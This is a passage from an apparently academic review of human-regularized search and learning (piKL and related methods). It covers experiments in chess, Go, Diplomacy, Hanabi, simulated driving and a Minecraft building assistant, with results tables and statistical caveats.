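| Go clone, moves predicted | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Maia1900, games won | – | 72.2 | 79.5 | 88.0 | 92.2 | 94.4 |
| Go clone, games won | – | 73.2 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 94.6 | 96.4 |

Search raised Maia1900's prediction accuracy from 53.2 to 54.3 percent and the Go clone's from 57.8 to 58.5 percent. These gains are small but much larger than the standard error, which is about 0.1 point or less. For both models, every setting from c = 10 to c = 1 improved both prediction and strength. The only setting that increased strength but reduced prediction accuracy was c = 0.5.

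The search also predicted the whole distribution of moves slightly better. Maia1900's cross-entropy fell from 1.440 to 1.418, and the Go clone's from 1.388 to 1.359. Jacob and colleagues calculated the probabilities from the penalized objective rather than from visit shares, because a human move that the search had never tried would have made the cross-entropy infinite.

Prediction accuracy rose by about one percentage point, yet the win rate was 88 percent, so a test on single moves may reveal little about a whole game.

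These win rates do not show whether the model with search plays at the level of real 1900-rated players, since it played only against its own anchor. Allie, a later chess program described in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), also searches with a model of human play and provides more direct evidence. It predicts how long a person would think about a position and searches longer when that time is long. In 7,483 games with 2,412 people, its playing strength differed from the intended level by an average of only 49 Elo points.

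### Why stronger players are easier to predict with search

Search helped Maia1100 by 0.2 points at most, Maia1500 by 0.5 and Maia1900 by 1.1. The best c was also lower for Maia1900, so smaller differences in value could change its move. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan further ahead and care more about small advantages. A clone picks moves without looking ahead, so it misses more of what these players do.

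Results at different time limits support this explanation. Search improved predictions for 1900-rated players by 0.8 points in games with three minutes per player and by 1.7 points in games with ten. People who have longer to think can calculate more, so modeling their calculations should help more.

In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) found a similar trend among much stronger players. His model takes the 16 moves to which a clone assigns the highest probabilities and adjusts those probabilities using a chess engine's evaluations. Compared with a version trained on the same games without the evaluations, the model had 2.3 percent lower cross-entropy for players rated 2800 to 2900 and 9.6 percent lower for those above 3000. The evaluations helped most when the clone's top move had a tactical flaw that the player avoided.

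Part of this trend may arise because the clone is less reliable at ratings with few human games. But Carlson also found that search improved predictions for professional Go players by about 2 percent and did almost nothing for amateurs. The gain was similar for professional games from 2014–15 and from 2025, so it probably does not come from players memorizing the moves of modern programs.

Search does not always help. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted a later version of Maia to 16 chess champions. Adding 100 iterations of tree search with c = 1.5 reduced the share of moves the model predicted from 45.5 to 26.3 percent. By the c/√N formula, the penalty was about as strong as in the c = 1 column of the table, where search improved Maia1900, so its strength doesn't explain the drop. Inaccurate value estimates for games between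 champions might, but the study did not test this.

Sogliuzzo and colleagues also compared the overall pattern of moves and found that search brought it closer to the champions'. They caution that search may only have smoothed out differences between the distributions. A model that fails to predict almost three quarters of a player's moves would be a doubtful stand-in for that player, even if its overall pattern of moves resembles the player's.

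Better clones have since improved prediction of ordinary players' next moves more than search did. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that its new model, Maia-3, predicts 57.1 percent of moves without search. On the same test, the original Maia networks predict 51.6 percent and Allie predicts 55.7 percent, or 55.9 percent with search. The comparison does not cover playing strength, where search had made the larger difference in the earlier experiments.

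### Players who move at the same time

Tree search works in chess because a player can see the current position and reply to the opponent's last move. In Diplomacy, seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. The value of an order depends on what the others choose at the same time, so tree search cannot assign it a fixed Q-value.

Programs for such games often use regret minimization. The program imagines playing the same turn many times, and each player gradually shifts towards the actions that would have done better. In the algorithm called hedge, each player i keeps a running total, R(a), for every action. After each imagined round, the total changes by the action's regret:

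new R(a) = R(a) + u(a, others' actions) − Σ π(a′) × u(a′, others' actions).

Here u is the player's reward, and the sum is what the player's current policy would have earned on average. An action's total rises if it would have earned more than the policy. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(R(a)). In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of these policies approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

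Nothing in hedge favors human play. Jacob and colleagues therefore created piKL-hedge, in which each player's utility includes a penalty for leaving the anchor:

U(π) = u(π, others' policies) − λ × KL(π‖τ).

In each imagined round, every player samples an action from its current policy. The algorithm then adds to a running total, CV(a), the reward that each possible action would have earned against the others' sampled actions. In round t, the policy is

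π(a) ∝ exp[(η × CV(a) + tλη × log τ(a)) / (1 + tλη)],

where η is a learning rate. After many rounds, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula approaches τ(a) × exp(average reward of a / λ). This is the anchored policy from before, with an action's average reward against the other players in place of a fixed Q. The agent finally plays according to the average of its policies over all rounds.

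A simple game shows why the anchor may help when players need to coordinate. Two players each choose left or right, and both score 1 if they match. Agreeing on left is as good an equilibrium as agreeing on right, so nothing in ordinary hedge favors the side that people use. If people go right 90 percent of the time and λ is 1, each player goes right 96 percent of the time in the piKL-hedge solution, because the reward for matching strengthens the convention supplied by the anchor. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the conventions of human drivers rather than one it worked out by itself.

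### What the proofs guarantee

Jacob and colleagues prove that in any game of this kind, with any number of players, the KL divergence between a player's average policy and the anchor eventually stays at or below D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the possible rewards.

Their equilibrium result covers only two-player zero-sum games, where the average policies approach a Nash equilibrium of the game with the penalties included. In the original game, a player could still gain up to λ × log(1/τ_min) by deviating, where τ_min is the smallest probability that the anchor gives to any action. If τ_min is 0.01, this bound is 0.46 for λ = 0.1 and 0.0046 for λ = 0.001. If the anchor gives any action zero probability, the bound is infinite and guarantees nothing.

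Diplomacy has seven players and is not zero-sum between any two of them, so the equilibrium result does not apply to it. The evidence that piKL-hedge plays Diplomacy well comes from experiments.

### Results in Diplomacy without negotiation

The Diplomacy board is a map of Europe with 34 supply centers, and a player wins by controlling 18. If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their number of centers divided by the sum of those squared numbers for all players. Players can hardly win without help from others. In the full game they negotiate in private, but Jacob and colleagues used the no-press version, which allows no messages.

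On each turn, the agent took up to 30 likely actions for every player from a clone trained on human games. An action is a full set of orders for a player's units. A second network, also based on human games, estimated how good the resulting position would be for each player. The agent then ran 512 rounds of piKL-hedge over these actions, with the clone as the anchor.

The table shows each agent's average score against six copies of the clone over about 700 games. An agent equal to the clone would score 14.3 percent, one seventh of the total.

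| Agent | Average score against six clones |
|---|---|
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| Hedge with no anchor | 46.5% |

With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted the orders in 226 human games about as well as the clone did, and it played better. With λ = 0.001, it predicted people's orders less well than the clone but about 6 percent better than the searches without an anchor, and it scored higher than those searches. Its lead in score is probably real, but the standard errors are as high as 1.7 points, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Two earlier agents trained by reinforcement learning predicted only 29.1 and 37.8 percent of people's orders.

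A light penalty probably improved the score because the six opponents were models trained to imitate people. Ordinary hedge computes a strategy for use against equilibrium players, and these opponents did not play an equilibrium. Self-play agents in Overcooked failed for a similar reason.

The advantage was smaller against mixed opponents. Jacob and colleagues filled the seven seats at random from a pool of eight agents, some clones and some search agents. With λ = 0.001, piKL-hedge scored 32.9 percent, and the best unanchored search scored 31.3 percent. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

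Developers also have to choose between strength and resemblance to people, since no value of λ maximized both. The setting that matched the clone at predicting people scored less than half as much as the strongest setting. Search improved on the clone's predictions in chess and Go but only equaled them in Diplomacy, possibly because the agent looked just one turn ahead and relied on uncertain estimates of each position. The value network trained directly on human games was not accurate enough, so the researchers had to retrain it on positions reached after the clone had played several more phases.

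### What an anchored model needs

Anchored search needs a reward function and a way to estimate the value of an action. Chess and Go provide both, since the rules define winning and millions of recorded games show which positions lead to it. Household tasks such as tidying a kitchen have no built-in score. When the person's goal is hidden, the designers need a reward and value estimates for every goal the person might have. Laidlaw and colleagues later met these requirements in Minecraft, where they used piKL to simulate a builder.

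The model also inherits the gaps in the anchor's data. An action with an anchor probability of zero stays at zero, however valuable it is. In Diplomacy, the agent searched only over the clone's list of candidate actions. Distribution shift also makes the anchor less reliable in unfamiliar situations, but the penalty ties the planner to it just as firmly there. Like other clones trained on many people, the anchor cannot represent one person's habits.

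Adding search makes a clone choose actions with higher estimated values. This is the right correction when a clone plays worse than the people it imitates, but a clone of the weakest players may already play better than they do. Search added little to predictions for players rated 1100, and most assistants' users will be far from expert at the task.

Search is also slow, which matters for a model that has to act millions of times while an assistant trains. With 50 iterations, each move requires about 50 network evaluations instead of one. Developers can avoid this by applying the penalty while they train the human model, so that it doesn't need to search when it acts. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) does this for simulated driving by training with PPO plus a KL penalty towards a clone. But Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in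 KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that penalties towards common kinds of cloned policies can make such training slow and unstable and leave the final policy worse than it could have been.

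## Human-regularized agents paired with people in Hanabi and Diplomacy

Anchored search predicted human moves well in chess, Go and Diplomacy, but an agent that predicts people well may still be a poor partner. In 2022, researchers at Meta AI took two agents built around the same penalty and tested them in games with people. One played the card game Hanabi with a single partner who shared its score, and the other played Diplomacy with six people who were both possible allies and rivals.

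### Why strangers struggle at Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players, who can see each other's cards but not their own. The two-player game has 50 cards in five colors, numbered 1 to 5. The pair tries to play one card of each number in every color, in ascending order, and earns a point for each success, up to 25.

On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a color or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The pair starts with eight hints and gets one back for each discard. A third wrongly played card ends the game, and under the usual rules the score then drops to zero.

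Because hints are scarce, players attach extra meanings to them. These meanings differ between groups, so a stranger is likely to misread the hints. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) found that learning agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together.

A method called Other-Play removes some of these conventions by training agents not to depend on arbitrary choices. For example, colors in Hanabi are interchangeable, so a rule that gives red a special meaning could just as well have used blue. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) lists published average scores for Other-Play of 24.1 points with a copy of itself, 22.5 with separately trained agents and 15.8 with a small group of people. Agents trained this way can work with each other without having learned the conventions people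 use.

### Three stages with a human anchor

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, learned those conventions from about 240,000 two-player games on the website BoardGameArena. They first trained a model to imitate human players, and this clone predicted 63.6 percent of human moves. People averaged 15.9 points in the training games, while two copies of the clone playing together averaged 19.7, partly because each copy always took its most probable action. The clone still played at an intermediate level, so it was a poor model of strong players.

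In the first stage of their method, piKL3, Hu and colleagues improved this cloned human model with search anchored to it. A player cannot see their own cards, so a second network proposed hands that would fit the game so far. The search then simulated what would follow each legal action and used the average result as the action's value. Hu and colleagues drew each player's λ from ranges centered on 1, 2, 5 and 10. A lower λ gives stronger play that is less like the clone's.

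They generated 250,000 games this way, which took 500 graphics processors 42 hours. They then trained a new network to imitate the games, with the center of the λ range as an extra input. This produced a human model with an adjustable skill level that no longer needed to search before each move.

The second stage trained a best response to this model through Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action. The agent chose the action with the highest

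Q(a) + λ × log π_BC(a),

where π_BC is the original clone and λ is 0.1. If the clone considers one action ten times less likely than another, the agent takes it only when its estimated value is at least 0.23 points higher. This keeps the agent close to familiar play when the choice matters little. It also discourages strange moves that happen to make the artificial partner play well but would confuse a person.

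The third stage added anchored search during the game, for situations that training had not covered. The anchor was the second-stage agent and λ was 2, so an action that was ten times less likely than another under the anchor had to be worth about 4.6 points more before the search favored it. The search was therefore likely to change the agent's action only to avoid a serious mistake, such as losing the last life.

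The next table shows how the average score rose over the first two stages in simulated games.

| Pair | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two clones | 19.72 |
| Two improved human models, λ = 10 | 21.81 |
| Two improved human models, λ = 1 | 22.66 |
| Best response with improved human model, λ = 10 | 22.99 |
| Best response with improved human model, λ = 1 | 23.34 |

Hu and colleagues did not report a simulated score for the third stage. They also lacked the budget to test the stages separately with people, so nobody knows which stages improve play with a human partner.

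### How people scored with piKL3

Their baseline, BR-BC, was an ordinary best response to the clone, like the assistant that Carroll and colleagues trained for Overcooked. It averaged 23.19 points with the clone. Hu and colleagues suspected that such a high score with a mediocre partner came from exploiting the clone's errors.

In the first experiment, 56 people each played one game with BR-BC, one with piKL3 and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The participants ranged from newcomers to experts. The researchers disabled the chat, gave every player a random name and made the agents pause before moving, so that participants could not easily tell which partner they had.

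| Participants | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperformed the human experts. The 2.6-point difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error if the games are treated as independent, so the conclusion is less secure than it sounds. Pairs of experts did far better than an expert paired with either agent, probably because the two experts knew the same conventions.

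The experiment found no clear difference between piKL3 and BR-BC. Over all 56 games, piKL3 earned 25 more points in total, 20 of them in games with the two newcomers. Beginners and intermediate players scored slightly higher with BR-BC, so for most participants piKL3's human model, which needs much more compute, brought no visible benefit.

A second experiment focused on experts, whom the original clone represented worst. They alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which agent they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 points over 111 games with BR-BC. They achieved a perfect score in 32 percent of games with piKL3 and 23 percent with BR-BC.

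Hu and colleagues report p-values of .097 for the average score and .058 for perfect games. These values match one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would give about .19 and .11. The results are weak evidence that a better model of strong players helps an agent work with them.

### When human games are scarce

Few tasks come with 240,000 recorded games, and *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) tests what developers can do with 1,858 two-player games. These games come from a collection of more than 100,000, which the researchers used in full to build human proxies. They trained clones on the collection, then trained the clones further through self-play with a KL penalty for diverging from the original clone. They let other researchers play with the proxies online but kept the proxies private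 so that nobody could train on them.

A clone of the small dataset averaged only 2.1 points with the proxies, but a best response trained with such a clone averaged 19.4. Evidently a human model can play very badly and still be useful for training an assistant. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained a best response with a clone of the entire collection, it averaged 22.6, nearly as much as the proxies scored together.

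Off-belief learning, which used no human games, was the best method under the data limit, averaging 21.0 points. It starts with an agent that relies on the facts of the game and ignores what its partner's moves might signal, then builds more sophisticated agents from it. Hu and colleagues had reported the opposite order when data was plentiful. Methods without human data scored about 16 with a clone of BoardGameArena players, while piKL3 and BR-BC scored about 23. The partners in the two comparisons came from different websites, which may explain part of the reversal.

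Fictitious Co-Play, which had beaten a clone-trained assistant in Overcooked, averaged only 14.0. Its self-play partners may vary widely without any of them using hints as people do. Dizdarević and colleagues left games between people and the proxies to future work, so this ranking depends on how closely the proxies resemble the players of one online community.

### Equal scores, different partners

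All these comparisons measure the pair's score, which doesn't show what playing with the agent was like. Siu and colleagues asked 29 people to play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. Other-Play was designed for unfamiliar partners and SmartBot was not, so the researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to like it more.

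Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly (p = .71). But when participants compared the two agents directly, they preferred SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which agent they trusted more, which they understood better and which understood them better. They were divided only on mental workload. Their comments suggest that some found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up trying to work with it. One complained after several hints, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

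Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one short of a perfect score. All three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference, although their totals over three games were higher with Other-Play (57, 68 and 70) than with SmartBot (28, 48 and 35).

The 19 players who rated their experience highly judged Other-Play much more harshly than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner makes harder. Experts are likely to be the first users of assistants in specialized work, so their dislike could matter more than the average score.

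The sample was small and consisted mostly of experienced players, and the cards dealt varied from game to game, so the lack of a significant difference in score does not prove that the agents were equally good. The difference in preference was much clearer. A later experiment with 241 people, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), also found that the final score predicted people's preferences less well than other measures did, such as how varied the agent's actions were and how well it worked with other agents.

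Neither of Siu and colleagues' agents had trained on human games. An anchored agent might be easier to understand because its moves are more familiar, but Hu and colleagues published no participant ratings. Researchers are still developing ways to measure how people perceive their partners. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used games between 94 people and human, rule-based and learned Hanabi partners to help validate a questionnaire on how cooperative a partner seems.

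### Moving the anchor into training in Diplomacy

The earlier Diplomacy agent applied its anchor only when choosing orders during a game. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) also applied it throughout self-play training. On every turn of a training game, one network proposes likely orders for each of the seven players. Anchored regret minimization then calculates how often each player should use them, with a model trained to imitate human play as the anchor. The first network is trained to propose the resulting choices, and a second is trained to estimate the value of the positions they lead to.

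The clone stays fixed, so the pull towards human play doesn't weaken as the agent improves. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent without a penalty for departing from human play, and it drifted away even though it started from networks learned from human games. Anchored training also gives accurate values for positions that strong players reach, which networks trained only on human games had valued poorly.

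The other change was to replace the single λ with several values. In each imagined round, the algorithm draws a λ at random for every player, as if each might be a different type of person. If scores are shares of the total, a one-percentage-point advantage over another order raises an order's odds by about 10 percent at λ = 0.1, but multiplies them by 2.7 at λ = 0.01 and by about 22,000 at λ = 0.001. A high λ represents someone who follows habit even when another order would score slightly better, and a low λ represents someone who almost always takes the better option.

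When planning a move in a real game, the agent assumes that each player's λ is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001, but it chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001. This lets it play strongly without expecting everyone else to do so. On the first turn it uses higher values, which make its openings more varied and more like human ones.

### A tournament with 62 people

Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions of their agent, Diplodocus. The types in training had λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1 for Diplodocus-Low, and 0.01 and 0.1 for Diplodocus-High. The researchers compared both versions with BRBot, trained as a best response to the clone, and DORA, which learned through self-play without human data.

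Each agent played 50 games against six people at a time, for 200 games in all. The players came from Diplomacy mailing lists and a Diplomacy website. They knew that one of the seven players was a machine but not which one, and the organizers paid them by the hour to reduce the incentive to collude. The table gives average scores and each agent's Elo rank among the 43 humans and agents with at least five games. An equal share of the score would be 14.3 percent.

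| Agent | Score with other agents | Score with people | Rank in tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% | 32 |

DORA scored no better than an average player, although it had done well with copies of itself. It trailed Diplodocus-High by almost three standard errors, so the advantage of training with human data is fairly secure. Diplodocus-High and BRBot differed by four points, which Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge is well within the margin of error. The games with other agents provide stronger evidence that anchored training is better than a plain best response, because their standard errors were only one percentage point.

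Three expert players also reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which agent had played them. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional", and another called it "very weak".

Their comments on BRBot suggest what a best response to a clone can get wrong. BRBot offered support to nearly everyone, sometimes in ways that would have lost it territory, and one expert pointed out that signaling friendship to every player gives them no information. Such offers may have worked with the clones it trained against. Diplodocus-Low, according to one expert, seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, which could end cooperation before it brought any benefit. Diplomacy rewards agents for their own score, so a strong result there does not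 mean an agent would be a dependable assistant.

### Driving partners tested on recordings

Self-play can also produce cars that avoid each other but drive in ways people would not expect. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated drivers using PPO with a penalty for deviating from a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving. In 10,000 unfamiliar traffic scenes where every other vehicle followed a recorded human path, the penalty reduced collisions from 27.3 to 14.7 percent. When the trained policy controlled all the vehicles, it reduced them only from 8.9 to 6.4 percent, so much of the benefit came from compatibility with human driving. However, recorded cars cannot react to the simulated car, and some will hit it from behind whatever it does. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play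 and a pinch of human data* therefore separately counts the collisions that the agent caused. Adding 30 minutes of human data to 20 billion steps of self-play cut these from 2.1 to 0.7 percent. The researchers also tested their drivers with a rule-based model that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, but neither study included people at the wheel.

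## Eight human models compared in a Minecraft building task

Laidlaw and colleagues made eight human models for a Minecraft building task in which the assistant has to work out what the person wants. Hu and colleagues compared two human models in Hanabi, where both players know what earns points. Laidlaw's team measured how well each model predicted people and how fast it built, and trained an assistant with each. The models that combined a behavioral clone with planning produced the best assistants in simulation, although a clone alone predicted people's individual actions slightly better.

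### A blueprint that the assistant cannot see

The task takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, where players build with cubes. A person and an assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which is either empty or filled with one of nine kinds of block. The person sees the blueprint of a house as a transparent overlay, while the assistant sees only the grid and what the person does. At each timestep, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Blocks never run out, so the assistant cannot help just by collecting materials.

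The blueprints come from an earlier study that asked people to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank the larger houses to fit the grid and kept separate sets for training and testing. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, the number of ways to fill 400 positions with ten options each. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, so an assistant like CLIPS could consider each one.

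Real houses follow patterns, so a few blocks can reveal a lot about the rest. Some help also requires little knowledge of the blueprint. For example, once the person has dug the outline of a foundation, the assistant can safely dig out the inside. Adding the final decorations requires much more specific information.

The players' shared reward depends on the edit distance, which is the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current grid into the blueprint:

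reward = distance before the players act − distance after they act.

A correct place or break action earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. An assistant unsure about a block therefore gains on average from acting only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, but it learned to build very little, probably because most of its early guesses lost points. Their method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network with a memory uses everything that has happened so far to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A tree search uses these predictions to compare possible actions, and the network learns to propose the actions the search favored. Training compares the network's predictions with the true blueprint and the human model's actions, so the network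 learns to predict whatever that model does. In a test with a cloned human model, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the clone's place and break actions from 200 to 158. The best PPO assistant built 7 percent and reduced them to 191.

### Builders made from rewards, recordings or both

Two of the human models learned from reward alone, by building houses without a partner. One was trained with PPO and an entropy bonus, which approximates Boltzmann rationality. The other was trained with AlphaZero, which combines tree search with a neural network. The AlphaZero model lost 0.2 points whenever it did nothing, to encourage it to explore.

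Three other models were clones of human builders. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 episodes in which one of five people built a house. Four of the five had played Minecraft before. In nine episodes, the person built alone. In the other nine, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint, and the two could communicate only by watching each other. The researchers trained one clone on the solo episodes (BC-alone), one on the episodes with a helper (BC-with-assistant) and one on all 18 (BC-combined).

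Carroll and colleagues had suggested recording people as they played with the current version of the assistant. The nine episodes with a human helper partly serve this purpose because they show how people respond to help, but people may respond differently to a machine that makes stranger mistakes.

The remaining three models used piKL to search for actions that bring the building closer to the blueprint, each with one of the clones as its anchor policy. Unlike most of the chess and Go models, they had no value function to estimate what would happen beyond the end of the search.

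The piKL models also plan as though the other player will do nothing. They can still react to blocks the assistant has already placed, because those are part of the current grid. But a piKL builder might walk across the site to finish a wall that the assistant is about to complete.

### Good predictors and good builders

Laidlaw and colleagues measured each model's cross-entropy on the recorded human actions. They used cross-validation to test the clones and piKL models on recordings left out of training. To measure performance over a whole task, they also had each model build 1,000 houses alone. The table shows the percentage of the house completed after 3, 5, 10 and 20 minutes, followed by the cross-entropy for each type of recording.

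| Human model | 3 min | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 79 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 12.23 | 12.24 |
| AlphaZero | 82 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 6.85 | 6.52 |
| BC-alone | 8 | 13 | 30 | 58 | 2.11 | 2.15 |
| BC-with-assistant | 10 | 18 | 40 | 71 | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| BC-combined | 9 | 17 | 41 | 71 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| piKL-alone | 25 | 40 | 66 | 82 | 2.18 | 2.37 |
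| piKL-with-assistant | 26 | 42 | 74 | 92 | 2.25 | 2.29 |
| piKL-combined | 26 | 44 | 75 | 91 | 1.98 | 2.20 |
| People | 25 | 42 | 80 | 95 | – | – |

BC-combined's cross-entropy of 1.89 means that it gave the action a person took a probability of about 15 percent, measured as a geometric mean. The probability was 14 percent for piKL-combined, 0.1 percent for AlphaZero and 0.0005 percent for PPO. The game has more than 20,000 possible actions, most of them impossible at any given moment. A model that spread its probability evenly over 20,000 actions would give each one 0.005 percent, for a cross-entropy of 9.9, so PPO predicted people's actions worse than random guessing.

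The PPO model is an excellent builder, so a lack of skill does not explain its poor predictions. They more likely arise because people can place the blocks of a house in many orders and earn almost the same reward, while PPO can settle on one order and give the others almost no probability. An exact Boltzmann-rational model would give equally valuable actions equal probability, but PPO only approximates that model. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using PPO to imitate people than against Boltzmann rationality itself, though nobody could calculate the exact model for a task this large.

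Both reward-trained models also built much faster than people, finishing about four fifths of the house in three minutes while people finished a quarter. The clones were slower than people, with BC-combined finishing 71 percent of the house after 20 minutes, compared with 95 percent for people. The piKL-combined model stayed within five percentage points of people at all four times measured.

BC-with-assistant predicted people with a helper slightly better than BC-alone did, while BC-alone was slightly better at predicting people building alone. BC-combined predicted people better than either clone in both situations. With so little data, doubling the number of episodes improved predictions more than matching the situation exactly.

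### Why the best predictor was a slow builder

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the clones suffer from compounding errors, in which one unusual action, such as placing a block just outside a wall, leads to unfamiliar situations and further mistakes. For example, suppose a person and a clone behave identically in familiar situations, where each makes a stray move about once in 20 actions. The person corrects it with the next action. The clone has seen few such corrections and takes 20 actions to return to a familiar situation, so it wastes about half of its actions, compared with about a tenth for the person.

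A test on the person's recorded actions would barely detect this difference, because the clone would predict the person as well as any model could in 20 of every 21 recorded situations. It would do badly only in the remaining one, but when it builds by itself, it spends half its time in such situations.

The planner in piKL can recover more quickly because it can compare any building with the blueprint. Removing a misplaced block earns a point even if no recorded person ever removed one from that position. The anchor may still favor poor actions in unfamiliar situations, but the reward steers the model toward better ones.

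Compounding errors probably do not explain the whole delay. BC-combined had built only 9 percent of the house after three minutes, compared with 25 percent for people, and it later caught up somewhat. If errors built up slowly, the clone would instead start at about the same pace as people and then fall behind. Either the errors take hold within the first few minutes or something else also slows the clone from the start. For example, a clone that samples each action separately might keep switching between walls instead of choosing one and finishing it, as a person might.

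### What memory, dropout and data augmentation added

With only 18 episodes, a clone can easily memorize the recordings instead of learning how people build. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. They also used data augmentation, which creates new examples by swapping block types. If wood becomes stone in the grid, the blueprint and the person's actions, the example still shows someone following a blueprint.

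The clones also had a memory of earlier steps, and each received its own previous action as an extra input. The next table shows how removing each of these features affected BC-combined.

| Version of BC-combined | Cross-entropy, person alone | Built after 10 min (%) | Built after 20 min (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 1.89 | 41 | 71 |
| No memory | 2.13 | 43 | 70 |
| No previous action | 2.40 | 44 | 71 |
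| No data augmentation | 2.41 | 35 | 62 |
| No dropout | 2.56 | 30 | 49 |

Every feature improved prediction, but only dropout and data augmentation clearly improved building, probably because both help the clone handle situations that differ from the recordings it was trained on.

The previous action helps predict what people will do because they often repeat what they just did, such as when they walk in a straight line or lay a row of blocks. Removing it raised the cross-entropy by 0.51 but did not slow the clone down or change how much of the house it built. A developer who looked only at cross-entropy would consider the previous action almost as important as data augmentation.

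Memory also lets a clone adapt to the kind of person it is imitating. The definition of the assistance game assumes that a person chooses each action from the current state and the goal alone, but Laidlaw and colleagues found that a clone with memory predicted people better. They point out that such a clone can represent a mixture of people, for example with different levels of skill. If a builder is slow or careless early in an episode, the clone can predict more of the same. Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution adapts in a similar way without recordings.

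### How closely the planner should follow the clone

c_PUCT is the constant c in the tree-search rule, so a higher value keeps a piKL model closer to its clone. Laidlaw and colleagues tested three values with BC-combined as the clone. The first row of the table shows BC-combined without search.

| Setting | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with helper | 3 min | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min |
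|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone without search | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9 | 17 | 41 | 71 |
| c_PUCT = 50 | 1.91 | 2.08 | 21 | 36 | 65 | 88 |
| c_PUCT = 30 | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26 | 44 | 75 | 91 |
| c_PUCT = 10 | 2.28 | 2.61 | 39 | 60 | 82 | 92 |
| People | – | – | 25 | 42 | 80 | 95 |

Even a little planning made the model build much faster. At c_PUCT = 50, cross-entropy on the solo recordings rose by only 0.02, but the share of the house built after ten minutes rose from 41 to 65 percent. Lowering c_PUCT to 30 added another 0.07 to the cross-entropy and brought the model close to people's pace. At 10, prediction became much worse and the model built too quickly at first, finishing 60 percent of the house in five minutes compared with people's 42 percent.

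Laidlaw and colleagues chose a setting of 30 as a compromise between prediction and pace. Because they chose it partly for its match with people, that match is weaker evidence for piKL than if they had fixed the setting in advance. Still, this single setting came close to people's progress at four different times, which neither the clones nor the reward-trained models did. They did not report how assistants trained with the other two settings performed, so another value could be better for training one.

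A moderate amount of search had improved the prediction of human moves in chess and Go, but in Minecraft all three search settings made it worse. One possible reason is that the search was run on the assumption that the other player does nothing, which is correct when someone builds alone but wrong when they have a helper. That would explain why adding search at c_PUCT = 30 raised cross-entropy more for people with a helper (by 0.21) than for people building alone (by 0.09).

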